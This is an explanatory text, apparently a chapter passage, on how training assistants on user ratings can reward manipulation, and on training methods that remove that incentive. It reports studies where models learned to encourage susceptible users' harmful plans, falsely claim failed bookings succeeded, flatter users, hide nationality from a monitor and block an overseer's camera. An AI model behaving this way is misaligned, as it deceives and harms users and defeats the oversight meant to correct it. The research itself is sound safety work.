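The grader that o3 catered to was a program. Ideally, researchers would test whether training on approval also teaches a model to influence people by training one on real users' ratings and recording what happened to those users. That would be expensive and might hurt some of them, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

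### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its responses. In each round, the researchers labeled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down, then trained the model to produce more responses like the thumbs-up ones. They repeated this until ratings stopped rising. A company that kept retraining its assistant on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would follow much the same cycle.

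| Scenario | What earns a high rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful that the user wants to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it, sometimes with advice on how |
| Booking a trip | The user's belief that all is well, although the booking tool has failed out of sight | Claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A pleasant first experience of something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks so that the user tries it |
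| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinions | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the model gave almost no harmful responses, except in some conversations about risky actions. It learned the harmful behavior within a few rounds, although it could discover new behavior only through random variation in its responses. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became much more harmful.

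Only the scenario about risky actions involves changing the user in order to change the rating. The model persuades the user to do something, the user enjoys it, and the enjoyment raises later ratings. In the therapy and politics scenarios, the model exploits a wish for support that the user already has, and in the booking scenario it gives a false account of its work. The risky-action scenario is therefore the closest of the four to induced satisfaction, but it is also the least convincing, because Williams and colleagues call its setup unrealistic.

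The conversations were also short. The model received its ratings within one or two exchanges, so it never had to go through a period of low ratings to make a user devoted to it. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase significantly compared with the shorter conversations. It remains theoretically possible that a model could learn to build a user's devotion slowly.

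#### When only a few users are susceptible

Many people who tell a therapist that they are tempted by drugs would disapprove if the therapist encouraged them to use drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. The susceptible users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The other users seemed independent and rewarded sound advice.

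Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans while still advising everyone else properly. It also did this when the susceptible users' backgrounds did not describe them as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them from other users.

This kind of targeting would be hard for a company to notice. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 users are susceptible. High ratings from the other 980 are still good evidence of good advice, so comparing ratings with benefit across all users would suggest that ratings are a good measure of benefit. An employee who read 50 randomly chosen conversations, each with a different user, would have about a 36 percent chance of missing all the susceptible users.

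Standard tests did not do much to reveal the harmful behavior either. Models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored no worse than the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and models trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored no differently from the original. The test questions presumably lacked the cues that triggered the behavior.

Paid raters are harder to target in this way because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its response, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. Users reveal a lot about themselves as they ask for help, and an assistant that can access earlier conversations has even more information about them.

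#### Safeguards that failed

The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the harmful behavior decreased only slightly. But the models' scores on the public tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safeguard had worked.

They then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations it judged harmful before training on the rest. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly the best. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was worse at recognizing this as harmful. In the therapy and politics scenarios, the filter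 recognized most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check. When the researchers let a model trained on therapy conversations reason in writing before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it does not establish the model's aim here.

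The experiments show that a model can learn during training to find and exploit people who reward harmful behavior. They do not measure how many such people exist, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react, and no real person was influenced or harmed.

### When raters are right but training goes wrong

Training on approval can also strengthen behavior that raters do not like, without changing the raters. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrate this in *Alignment Tampering*. They deliberately trained a model so that its better answers to prompts containing the words "can you" tended to include the word "AI", whether or not it was relevant.

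GPT-4.1 ranked the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Between otherwise similar answers, it chose the one without the word 79 percent of the time. But because the model's better answers contained the word, it appeared only in the preferred answer in 41 percent of the resulting training pairs. The reverse was true in only 0.12 percent. When people ranked the answers, the figures were 36 percent and 1.3 percent.

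A choice between two answers records which one is better but not why. A reward model trained on these choices therefore learned to favor a particular word as well as quality. In 77 percent of otherwise similar pairs, it gave a higher score to the answer containing the word. After reinforcement learning, the share of the assistant's answers containing the word rose from 19 to 100 percent.

Hahm and colleagues got similar results with more worrying content, including sexism, promotion of brands such as Nike, and a desire for self-preservation. In these tests, they picked the highest-scoring of up to 16 answers instead of retraining the model. Even a weak link between the unwanted content and quality was enough. Picking the best of 16 raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 11 percent to 33 percent when those answers were only slightly better than the others, but did not raise it when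 they were no better.

Existing remedies reduced the bias mainly by giving up some of the improvement in quality. Three reward models designed to resist such errors gave these results:

| Reward model | Highest share of answers with the unwanted word | How often the new answers beat the original model's |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | Over 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

The raters' approval in this experiment was good evidence that an answer was better, and the raters were neither flattered nor deceived. The problem arose when developers trained on that approval. In the same way, training could make an assistant more flattering if it happened to give its best advice in its most flattering tone, even if every user rated only the advice. Despite its name, "alignment tampering" does not require the model to know that it is in training. Hahm and colleagues built the link between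 bias and quality into their model, and leave open whether ordinary training produces such links.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training on users' ratings can contribute to flattery, as OpenAI found after releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model's responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

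OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) explained that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

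An invented example shows how this could happen without any fault in the main signal. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer wins whenever the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight.

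Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on a small number of live users, who seemed to like it. The new version also did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

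OpenAI released the update because the figures from users were favorable, despite its testers' vague unease, and later called this "the wrong call." The live test relied partly on thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training, so any flattery the model had learned from those ratings would have counted in its favor.

User feedback still had some use. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which fits the earlier point that complaints can stay informative when praise does not. User feedback was also among the evidence that convinced the company, within two days of the full release, that the model was misbehaving, though OpenAI does not say what that feedback consisted of.

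The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns like those of its testers block a release even when the live figures look good. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Giving it more weight should help where users eventually find out whether advice worked, but it would not correct for a lasting attachment.

Both accounts come from OpenAI itself, and neither gives figures for the live test. The company described its explanation as an early assessment, and the update made several changes at once, so nobody can tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. The episode shows that users' ratings can favor a model that its own developer considers worse, but not how many users were harmed.

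### Randomized studies of sycophantic advice

OpenAI's live test did not measure how flattery affected the people who liked it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied that effect in people in conflict with someone else (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026).

Researchers measured how often 11 leading models took the user's side. When users asked for advice or described conflicts or harmful plans, the models endorsed their actions 49 percent more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's behavior 51 percent of the time.

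In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. Those who read a supportive reply thought they were more in the right, by 62 percent in one experiment and 43 percent in the other. They were also 28 and 21 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. These results did not differ significantly with the reply's tone (warm or machine-like) or with whether participants believed a person had written it.

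Another 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight exchanges, those who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been, and about half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to use it again, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Both groups were about equally likely to describe their chatbot as objective.

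Cheng and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, so their results show that the chatbots influenced people's beliefs and intentions. But the comparison chatbot was instructed to treat the user's behavior as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The study therefore compared telling people they were right with telling them they were wrong, not with a neutral response. Some participants may have rated the critical chatbot lower because it criticized them unfairly.

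The evidence of harm is also stronger for the imagined disputes than for the real ones. In the imagined disputes, forum users had at least said that the person should apologize. The real conflicts were ambiguous and nobody else judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. The researchers also did not follow up to see what the participants did.

#### Three weeks of agreement

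In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used for comparison a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. A second step removed any remaining praise or agreement from its responses. In their main trial, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. They asked participants with a chatbot to discuss personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering or had done something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

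| Outcome | Sycophantic chatbot compared with neutral chatbot |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, mood after conversations, feeling understood by the chatbot | Higher |
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot as a source of advice | Weaker, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Lower, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference |
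| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference |
| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference |
| Emotional well-being | No detectable difference |

The sycophantic chatbot received higher ratings without a detectable gain in users' well-being, much like the warmer chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The higher helpfulness ratings may overstate how much it helped. In a separate experiment with 391 people, participants felt that a sycophantic chatbot gave them much more emotional support and recognition than a neutral one, but no more practical advice or new perspectives.

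The lower satisfaction with other people is the clearest sign of harm, but the difference was small, at less than a fifth of a point, and the researchers had planned to treat the measure as exploratory. It is also a satisfaction rating, so like any other it may not reflect how good those relationships were. Participants spent as much time with other people as before and felt no less understood by them, so their relationships may not have become worse. Participants may instead have begun to compare their friends with a chatbot that always agreed.

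That possibility matters for feedback because the chatbot would have changed the standards by which people judge something other than itself. Ibrahim and colleagues found some support for it. The closer people came to feeling as understood by the chatbot as by other people, the less satisfied they were with their social lives. But this is only a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign how understood people felt.

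In their additional study of 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral one. The large effects that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come partly from the critical chatbot persuading people that they were wrong. The two teams asked different questions, however, so their findings do not directly conflict.

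In a final experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three kinds of chatbot without knowing which was which, then chose one to continue with. About 55 percent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that used this test to decide which version to release would have released the sycophantic one.

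### Ratings of real conversations

Experiments with assigned topics cannot show how often such problems occur in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The team used automated tools so that nobody had to read the conversations.

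They looked for three ways in which a conversation might weaken a user's judgment. The assistant might distort the user's beliefs about reality, for instance by agreeing that the government was following him. It might make moral judgments for him, such as declaring his partner "toxic". It might also take over actions that should express his own values, for example by writing all his messages to that partner. One Claude model discarded conversations where none of this was relevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each problem.

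Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, though that would still be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues then examined a different set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down over about a year. They compared the thumbs-up rate in flagged conversations with the rate across all rated conversations. They looked separately at conversations where the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, or to have made a judgment or taken an action at odds with their own values.

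| What the assistant might distort | Thumbs-up rate where there was moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate where it appeared to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Moral and personal judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

Users seem to have been pleased with conversations that risked weakening their judgment, unless they came to regret the result. Users who adopt a false belief usually do not know that it is false. Most of those who appeared to have adopted one still held it when the conversation ended, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. By contrast, users who had sent messages that Claude wrote sometimes returned to say that the message "wasn't me". This is one reason to collect ratings after users know the consequences.

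But these results are only correlations, and they may partly reflect how the researchers identified the conversations. The researchers often recognized distorted judgments and actions by users' expressions of regret, and a user who has just expressed regret is likely to press thumbs-down. Selection could also have raised the above-average ratings. Users in flagged conversations often responded to the assistant's scripts with words like "perfect", and those who had adopted false beliefs sometimes thanked it for opening their eyes. If the classifier treated such enthusiasm as a sign of a problem, it would have picked out satisfied users.

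There is also no record of how the same users would have rated a more careful response. Sharma and colleagues found similar patterns across topics, so differences in topic are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But only some users leave ratings, and they may differ from the rest.

The classifier's errors also matter, especially for rare problems. In tests, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but by that measure, rating a moderate case as severe would count as a success. At a rate of 0.076 percent, the classifier would have flagged about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations as severe distortions of belief. If it had wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of those 1,140 would have been mistakes. The classifier could also have missed cases, because the first stage of filtering discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should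 have kept.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model of the kind used to train Claude would reproduce users' apparent preference for responses that take over their judgment. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to do this, generated 32 responses to each, and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring response from larger and larger samples. The share of selected responses that took over the user's judgment hardly changed as the samples grew. The reward model neither strongly favored such responses, as users' ratings might have suggested it would, nor discouraged them.

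### Approval that accompanies real help

None of these studies measured how often a high rating reflects real help, but there is reason to think it usually does. About 40 percent of the Claude conversations concerned software development, where users can often run the code to see whether it works. Even among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the classifier found no moderate or severe problem in about 92 percent. The assistant may not have helped in all of those conversations, and it may have flattered some users, since the researchers counted ordinary sycophancy as a mild problem.

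*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a trial in which a single chatbot session led to a sustained reduction in distress among people recovering from a breakup. Participants who used the chatbot also gave the program an average of 7.9 on a 0 to 10 scale of how strongly they would recommend it, while a control group that only completed surveys gave its version 5.8. The chatbot scored far higher for empathy too, so a conversation can be both warm and helpful. These averages do not show whether the people who gave the highest ratings recovered most, so the ratings may have identified the better program without identifying the people it helped.

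Users do not always welcome flattery, either. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who complained that ChatGPT would validate any position, which made its praise meaningless. Others valued its constant support, and some used it as an accessible substitute for therapy. That support may have benefited people with nobody else to talk to. But some users lost motivation and began to doubt their work when they realized that their confidence had rested on flattery. They would have given any earlier high ratings while they still believed the praise.

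## Training methods that remove the gain from influencing the evaluator

A developer can penalize flattery, but only the flattery a detector recognizes. When Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations before training, their model learned subtler harmful behavior that passed the filter. Another approach is to change how training assigns credit, so that influencing the evaluator brings the model no reward, even when the influence goes undetected.

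The simplest way to remove the gain from influencing the evaluator is to stop a system from setting its own reward. In the self-grading experiment by Africa and Ting, the Llama model's grades for its summaries exceeded its accuracy by 0.92 when those grades set its reward and by 0.55 when they did not. The prompts were the same in both cases, so the difference should come from the model's control over its reward.

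Taking away that control therefore removed about 40 percent of the inflation. Part of that reduction came from better summaries rather than lower grades. If the model without control was as accurate as when it did not grade itself, better accuracy explains 0.15 of the 0.37 difference. In arithmetic and film reviews, the models hardly inflated their grades once the grades no longer counted.

The reward then depended only on the answer, so a false grade no longer increased it. Some inflation was likely to remain because accurate grades were not rewarded either. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades for other reasons, such as influencing whether its developers deploy it.

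Developers can easily stop a model from grading itself, but they cannot remove the user from the evaluation because they want to learn from the user's judgment. They need a way to use that judgment without rewarding the model for changing it.

### Scoring the future by present standards

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that simulates the possible results of its actions and scores them with its current reward function. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite their own code, including the part defining their goals.

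In the earlier five-step example, an assistant spends two conversations making a user dependent, then gets perfect ratings without helping him. If the company scored every conversation by the user's present standards, a conversation that didn't help him would earn 0. Over 50 conversations, influence would earn 0 instead of 48, while helping would still earn 30. To train an assistant this way, the company needs a model of the user's present standards that it can apply to future conversations.

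The method has two versions, which differ in what the agent assumes about its future behavior. In the first, the agent expects to follow whatever reward function it has later. This gives it a reason to protect its current reward function, because a different one would lead it to act in ways that score badly under the current one. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, where the agent starts with a mistaken preference for rocks, the agent in this version avoids the user who would correct that preference.

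In the second version, the agent plans as if it would always follow its current function. It therefore gains nothing by causing or preventing a change to that function, so it does not avoid the user, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

The second version assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world without regard to what the reward function later becomes. Both assumptions are reasonable for a program on a server but doubtful for a person. For example, a devoted user might follow advice more readily and so be more likely to recover his deposit. The assistant could then gain by making him devoted, even if the outcome is scored by his present standards. He may also care about what kind of person he becomes, which a reward function of this kind leaves out.

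Serving a user's present standards can also lock in bad ones, as it did for Bob when he started out as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that encourages a user's unhealthy thought patterns because he endorsed them at the start, although he might have come to question them without the chatbot.

### Predicting what an uninfluenced user would say

Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that learns from counterfactual feedback, which is the feedback the user would have given if the agent had behaved in a fixed "safe" way. The designers choose a safe behavior that should influence people as little as possible. The agent predicts the reward function that this feedback would have produced and maximizes it. The agent's actual behavior cannot change what would have happened under the safe behavior, so it gains nothing by influencing the user.

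A company could give some users a plain assistant that never praises them or makes small talk. Those users' ratings would help the company predict how other users would judge its main assistant's answers if that assistant had not charmed them.

The prediction is reliable only if users form their judgments in the same way under both assistants. The method can also ignore changes of mind that should count. Suppose a tenant learns his rights from the main assistant and now wants blunter advice. If he would not have learned them from the plain assistant, the main one may keep serving the wishes he had before he knew his rights. The main assistant also cannot gain by changing what he would have said with the plain one, but it can gain by finding out what that is. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

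Another option is to treat all feedback as evidence about what the user really wants, but give less weight to feedback that the system may have corrupted. Designers then have to specify how corrupted feedback differs from sincere feedback, because the system never observes what the user really wants and so cannot learn the difference from feedback alone. The common assumption that users pursue their goals more or less rationally does not hold for a user whom the system has manipulated.

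Everitt and colleagues derive these results from causal diagrams and illustrate them with small worked examples. The results therefore show what an ideal agent would gain, but they don't establish how a trained language model would behave.

### Asking about an answer the system did not give

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a method in which the agent draws two actions independently from the same probability distribution at each step. It carries out one and asks a person how much they approve of the other. Training uses that approval to adjust only the probability of the action the person judged. The method doesn't require predicting what an uninfluenced user would say.

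Suppose an assistant gives candid and flattering answers equally often. The user approves more of candid answers, but receiving flattery puts him in a good mood, which adds 0.4 to any rating he gives.

| Answer he receives | His rating of a candid answer | His rating of a flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Flattering | 1.0 | 0.7 |

In ordinary training, the evaluator rates the answer he received. A candid answer scores 0.6 and a flattering one scores 0.7, so training makes the assistant more flattering. With decoupled approval, he rates an answer chosen independently of the one he received, so he is equally likely to be in a good mood whichever kind he rates. Candid answers then average 0.8 and flattering ones 0.5. His good mood raises both averages by 0.2, so the difference between them stays at 0.3 and training makes the assistant more candid.

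The general argument uses the formula for the average training update. Let k be the action the person judges, δ(k) their honest approval of it, and c the amount that the other action added to their rating. The term ∇log π(k) is the direction in which to adjust the model to make k more likely. Then:

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

The last average is always zero because probabilities add up to 1, so the model cannot make every action more likely at once. The corruption therefore drops out, however large it is. The formula separates c from k only because the agent draws the two actions independently.

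The argument also assumes that c is the same whichever action the person judges. Suppose instead that receiving flattery makes the user like it more, so that he then rates flattering answers 1 instead of 0.3 but still rates candid ones 0.6. If he receives each kind half the time, flattering answers average 0.65, and training favors them. The same happens whenever the assistant flatters more than about 43 percent of the time. If it rarely flatters to begin with, training will still steer it toward candor. Uesato and colleagues likewise suggest that their guarantee might hold if actions that raise their own ratings in this way are sufficiently unlikely, but they do not prove it.

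#### A test in a simulated world

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional room where an agent collected apples. The simulation stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent could corrupt the feedback by moving them. The agent could earn the most true reward by collecting the small apples and then unlocking a door to a large one.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
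|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not reach | 6% | 14.8 |

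With policy gradient, a standard training algorithm, decoupled approval reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering and presumably moved the blocks by accident.

Most of the improvement did not require decoupling, though. All four approval methods trained the agent to seek immediate approval, with no credit for later steps. Without decoupling, those agents tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but did not seek the blocks out.

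The detector's failure supports the case for changing incentives. The detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent had not trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

The approval in this test came from a program that had learned from the true rewards, so it was far more accurate than most users would be. A real user would have to predict the long-term effects of an answer he never received, which would be harder than judging advice he had followed. The method offers no protection if his prediction is wrong.

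### Leaving the user's changes out of the calculation

Sometimes designers cannot say how a person's views ought to develop, but do not want to reward a system for changing them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call parts of the world like these views "delicate", meaning that they are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Their method credits an action only for effects on the reward that do not pass through the delicate part.

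To calculate this credit, designers simulate what would happen after the action under consideration and what would happen after some default action. They take the delicate part from the second simulation and everything else from the first. If a user's way of rating is delicate, the company would judge the situation that the assistant's advice produces by the standards he would have had under a default assistant. The assistant would therefore get no credit for making him devoted.

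Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short one earns 10, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent trained with the new method calculates the value of the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one. It still takes the short path if the person falls in by accident, so it can respond to a change in the delicate part without having a reason to cause one.

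The earlier methods fit this framework, but each fills in the delicate part differently. Scoring by present standards holds it fixed, counterfactual feedback uses a safe policy, and decoupled approval uses a separate draw from the system's own policy.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) extends the approach to deception, using two simple games to study agents whose training leaves out the paths that reward it.

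#### Influence as a side effect

An agent with nothing to gain from changing people may still change them. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in a simulation of article recommendations with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who got good recommendations became more active. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the system to earn their loyalty.

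Removing the incentive to change users' interests slowed the drift in those interests without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy. It did not stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. An accurate system changed interests faster because it kept showing users topics they already liked.

Similarly, if a lonely user grows attached to anyone who answers patiently, an assistant trained only to answer well will produce attachment too. The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that ordinary behavior is unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides, but note that stability is hard to prove.

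The method is also hard to apply. Designers have to decide which parts of a person are delicate, observe beliefs or feelings well enough to model them, and know how those would have developed otherwise. Over more than one step, experiments alone cannot generally show how they would have developed, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. Simulating ten user types is much easier than simulating a friendship with a chatbot.

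### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, applied a related idea to language models. MONA credits each action only with the reward for that step, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also credits it with later rewards. An assistant that neglects a user for two conversations therefore gets 0 for both and no credit for the user's later devotion.

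On its own, that would also remove the reward for useful preparation, such as asking to see a tenancy agreement before giving advice. MONA therefore adds an overseer's forecast of how useful each step will be:

score for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval of the step's expected consequences

The assistant can still learn plans whose benefits come later, if the overseer can see why each step should help. It gains nothing from a plan that works only for reasons the overseer does not understand.

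Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, and gave both methods the same feedback in each. Two of the settings used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks.

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests that were correct but too easy, and programs that failed better tests | Lower measured reward, but better programs |
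| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that hid the nationality in their tone | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera (a small grid world) | An agent that blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | An agent that pushed in one box |

In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that avoided the penalty by describing the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. Changing only the stated nationality sharply reduced this model's accuracy, but not the MONA model's. The MONA model scored lower than the cheating model, but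 about as well as possible without using nationality.

These tests are good evidence that MONA can prevent a model from learning to set up its own later reward. They are less informative about users, because none of the tasks involved a user who could grow attached to the model, and the two that used a language model lasted only two steps. In the programming task, the researchers had also told the model to be a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

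#### What the overseer can still get wrong

MONA does not remove the gain from deceiving or flattering the overseer within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say it cannot solve sycophancy when a model chooses individual responses that match a user's beliefs. For example, MONA would remove the reward for slowly building a user's devotion, but it would not remove the reward for praising a user's bad business plan in a single response.

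MONA also requires the overseer to base approval on a forecast of an action's results, not on the observed results. In a variation on the loan task, a fixed copy of the model completed each application, and the researchers used the result as approval for the summary. Nationality reappeared in the summaries because its effect on the result again earned reward. This makes MONA awkward to combine with hindsight feedback, in which people judge advice by its consequences.

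Training on forecasts also has a drawback, because the system is unlikely to learn a brilliant plan that its overseer would reject. The researchers give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' misbehavior.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) adds a little evidence from the grid world with the camera. In the original team's published data, the cheating rate was 91.5 percent with ordinary training and zero with MONA and a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples, the best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under the perfect overseer. Heath trained this agent for only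 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. It had barely learned the task and had little chance to learn to cheat, so the result does not show that imperfect overseers are safe.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested more conventional remedies on language models. They trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small text-based worlds where the visible reward differed from a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Training widened the gap between the two. Assigning credit more precisely, prompting the models to explore and encouraging more varied actions did not close it. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before they found a safer one. When the reward is wrong, assigning credit more precisely evidently does not remove the need to change it.

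### Choosing between trained versions

A company can remove the gain from influence during training but reintroduce it when choosing which version to release. Suppose it trains ten assistants with MONA, and one happens to make users dependent, which training neither rewarded nor eliminated. The company then tests each assistant in 50 conversations with its own group of users and keeps the one with the highest ratings. In the five-step example, the helpful assistants average 0.6 per conversation and the one that creates dependence averages 0.96, so the company releases that one. If it makes slightly altered copies of the winner and repeats the test, it selects for influence over the long run, even though no assistant was trained to raise any rating beyond the next one.

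*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this effect with population-based training, in which developers train several systems side by side and periodically replace the worst fifth with copies of the best.

In one test, a system had to predict two random numbers, each averaging zero, so its best prediction for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying and became easier to predict next time. Systems did not learn to exploit this under ordinary training, because the bad prediction increased their error immediately and reduced it only later. With periodic copying, they often did. In a simulation of article recommendations, copying also made users' interests shift earlier, faster and further.

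As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the systems between environments, so that a system that changed one environment would not be there to benefit. A company could similarly switch each user to a different version of its assistant for every conversation. A version that made a user dependent would then raise the other versions' ratings as much as its own.

Rotation worked in the simple tests but not in the recommendation simulation. In Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's version of that simulation, users' interests drifted less at first because the systems learned more slowly, but drifted more in the end because the systems became more accurate. Rotation would also hide some real benefits. If one version taught users to handle disputes themselves, the other versions would share the credit.

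## Delayed judgments, control groups and outcomes outside the system's influence

A company still has to find out whether its assistant benefits users, even if training gives the assistant nothing to gain by influencing them. Instead of relying on end-of-conversation ratings, the company could compare users with people who did not have the assistant, ask users again later, ask their relatives, take physical measurements, or check events such as the return of a deposit. The assistant can affect all of these too, though usually less easily than ratings, and each leaves out part of what makes a life go well.

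### Real and sham stimulation for depression

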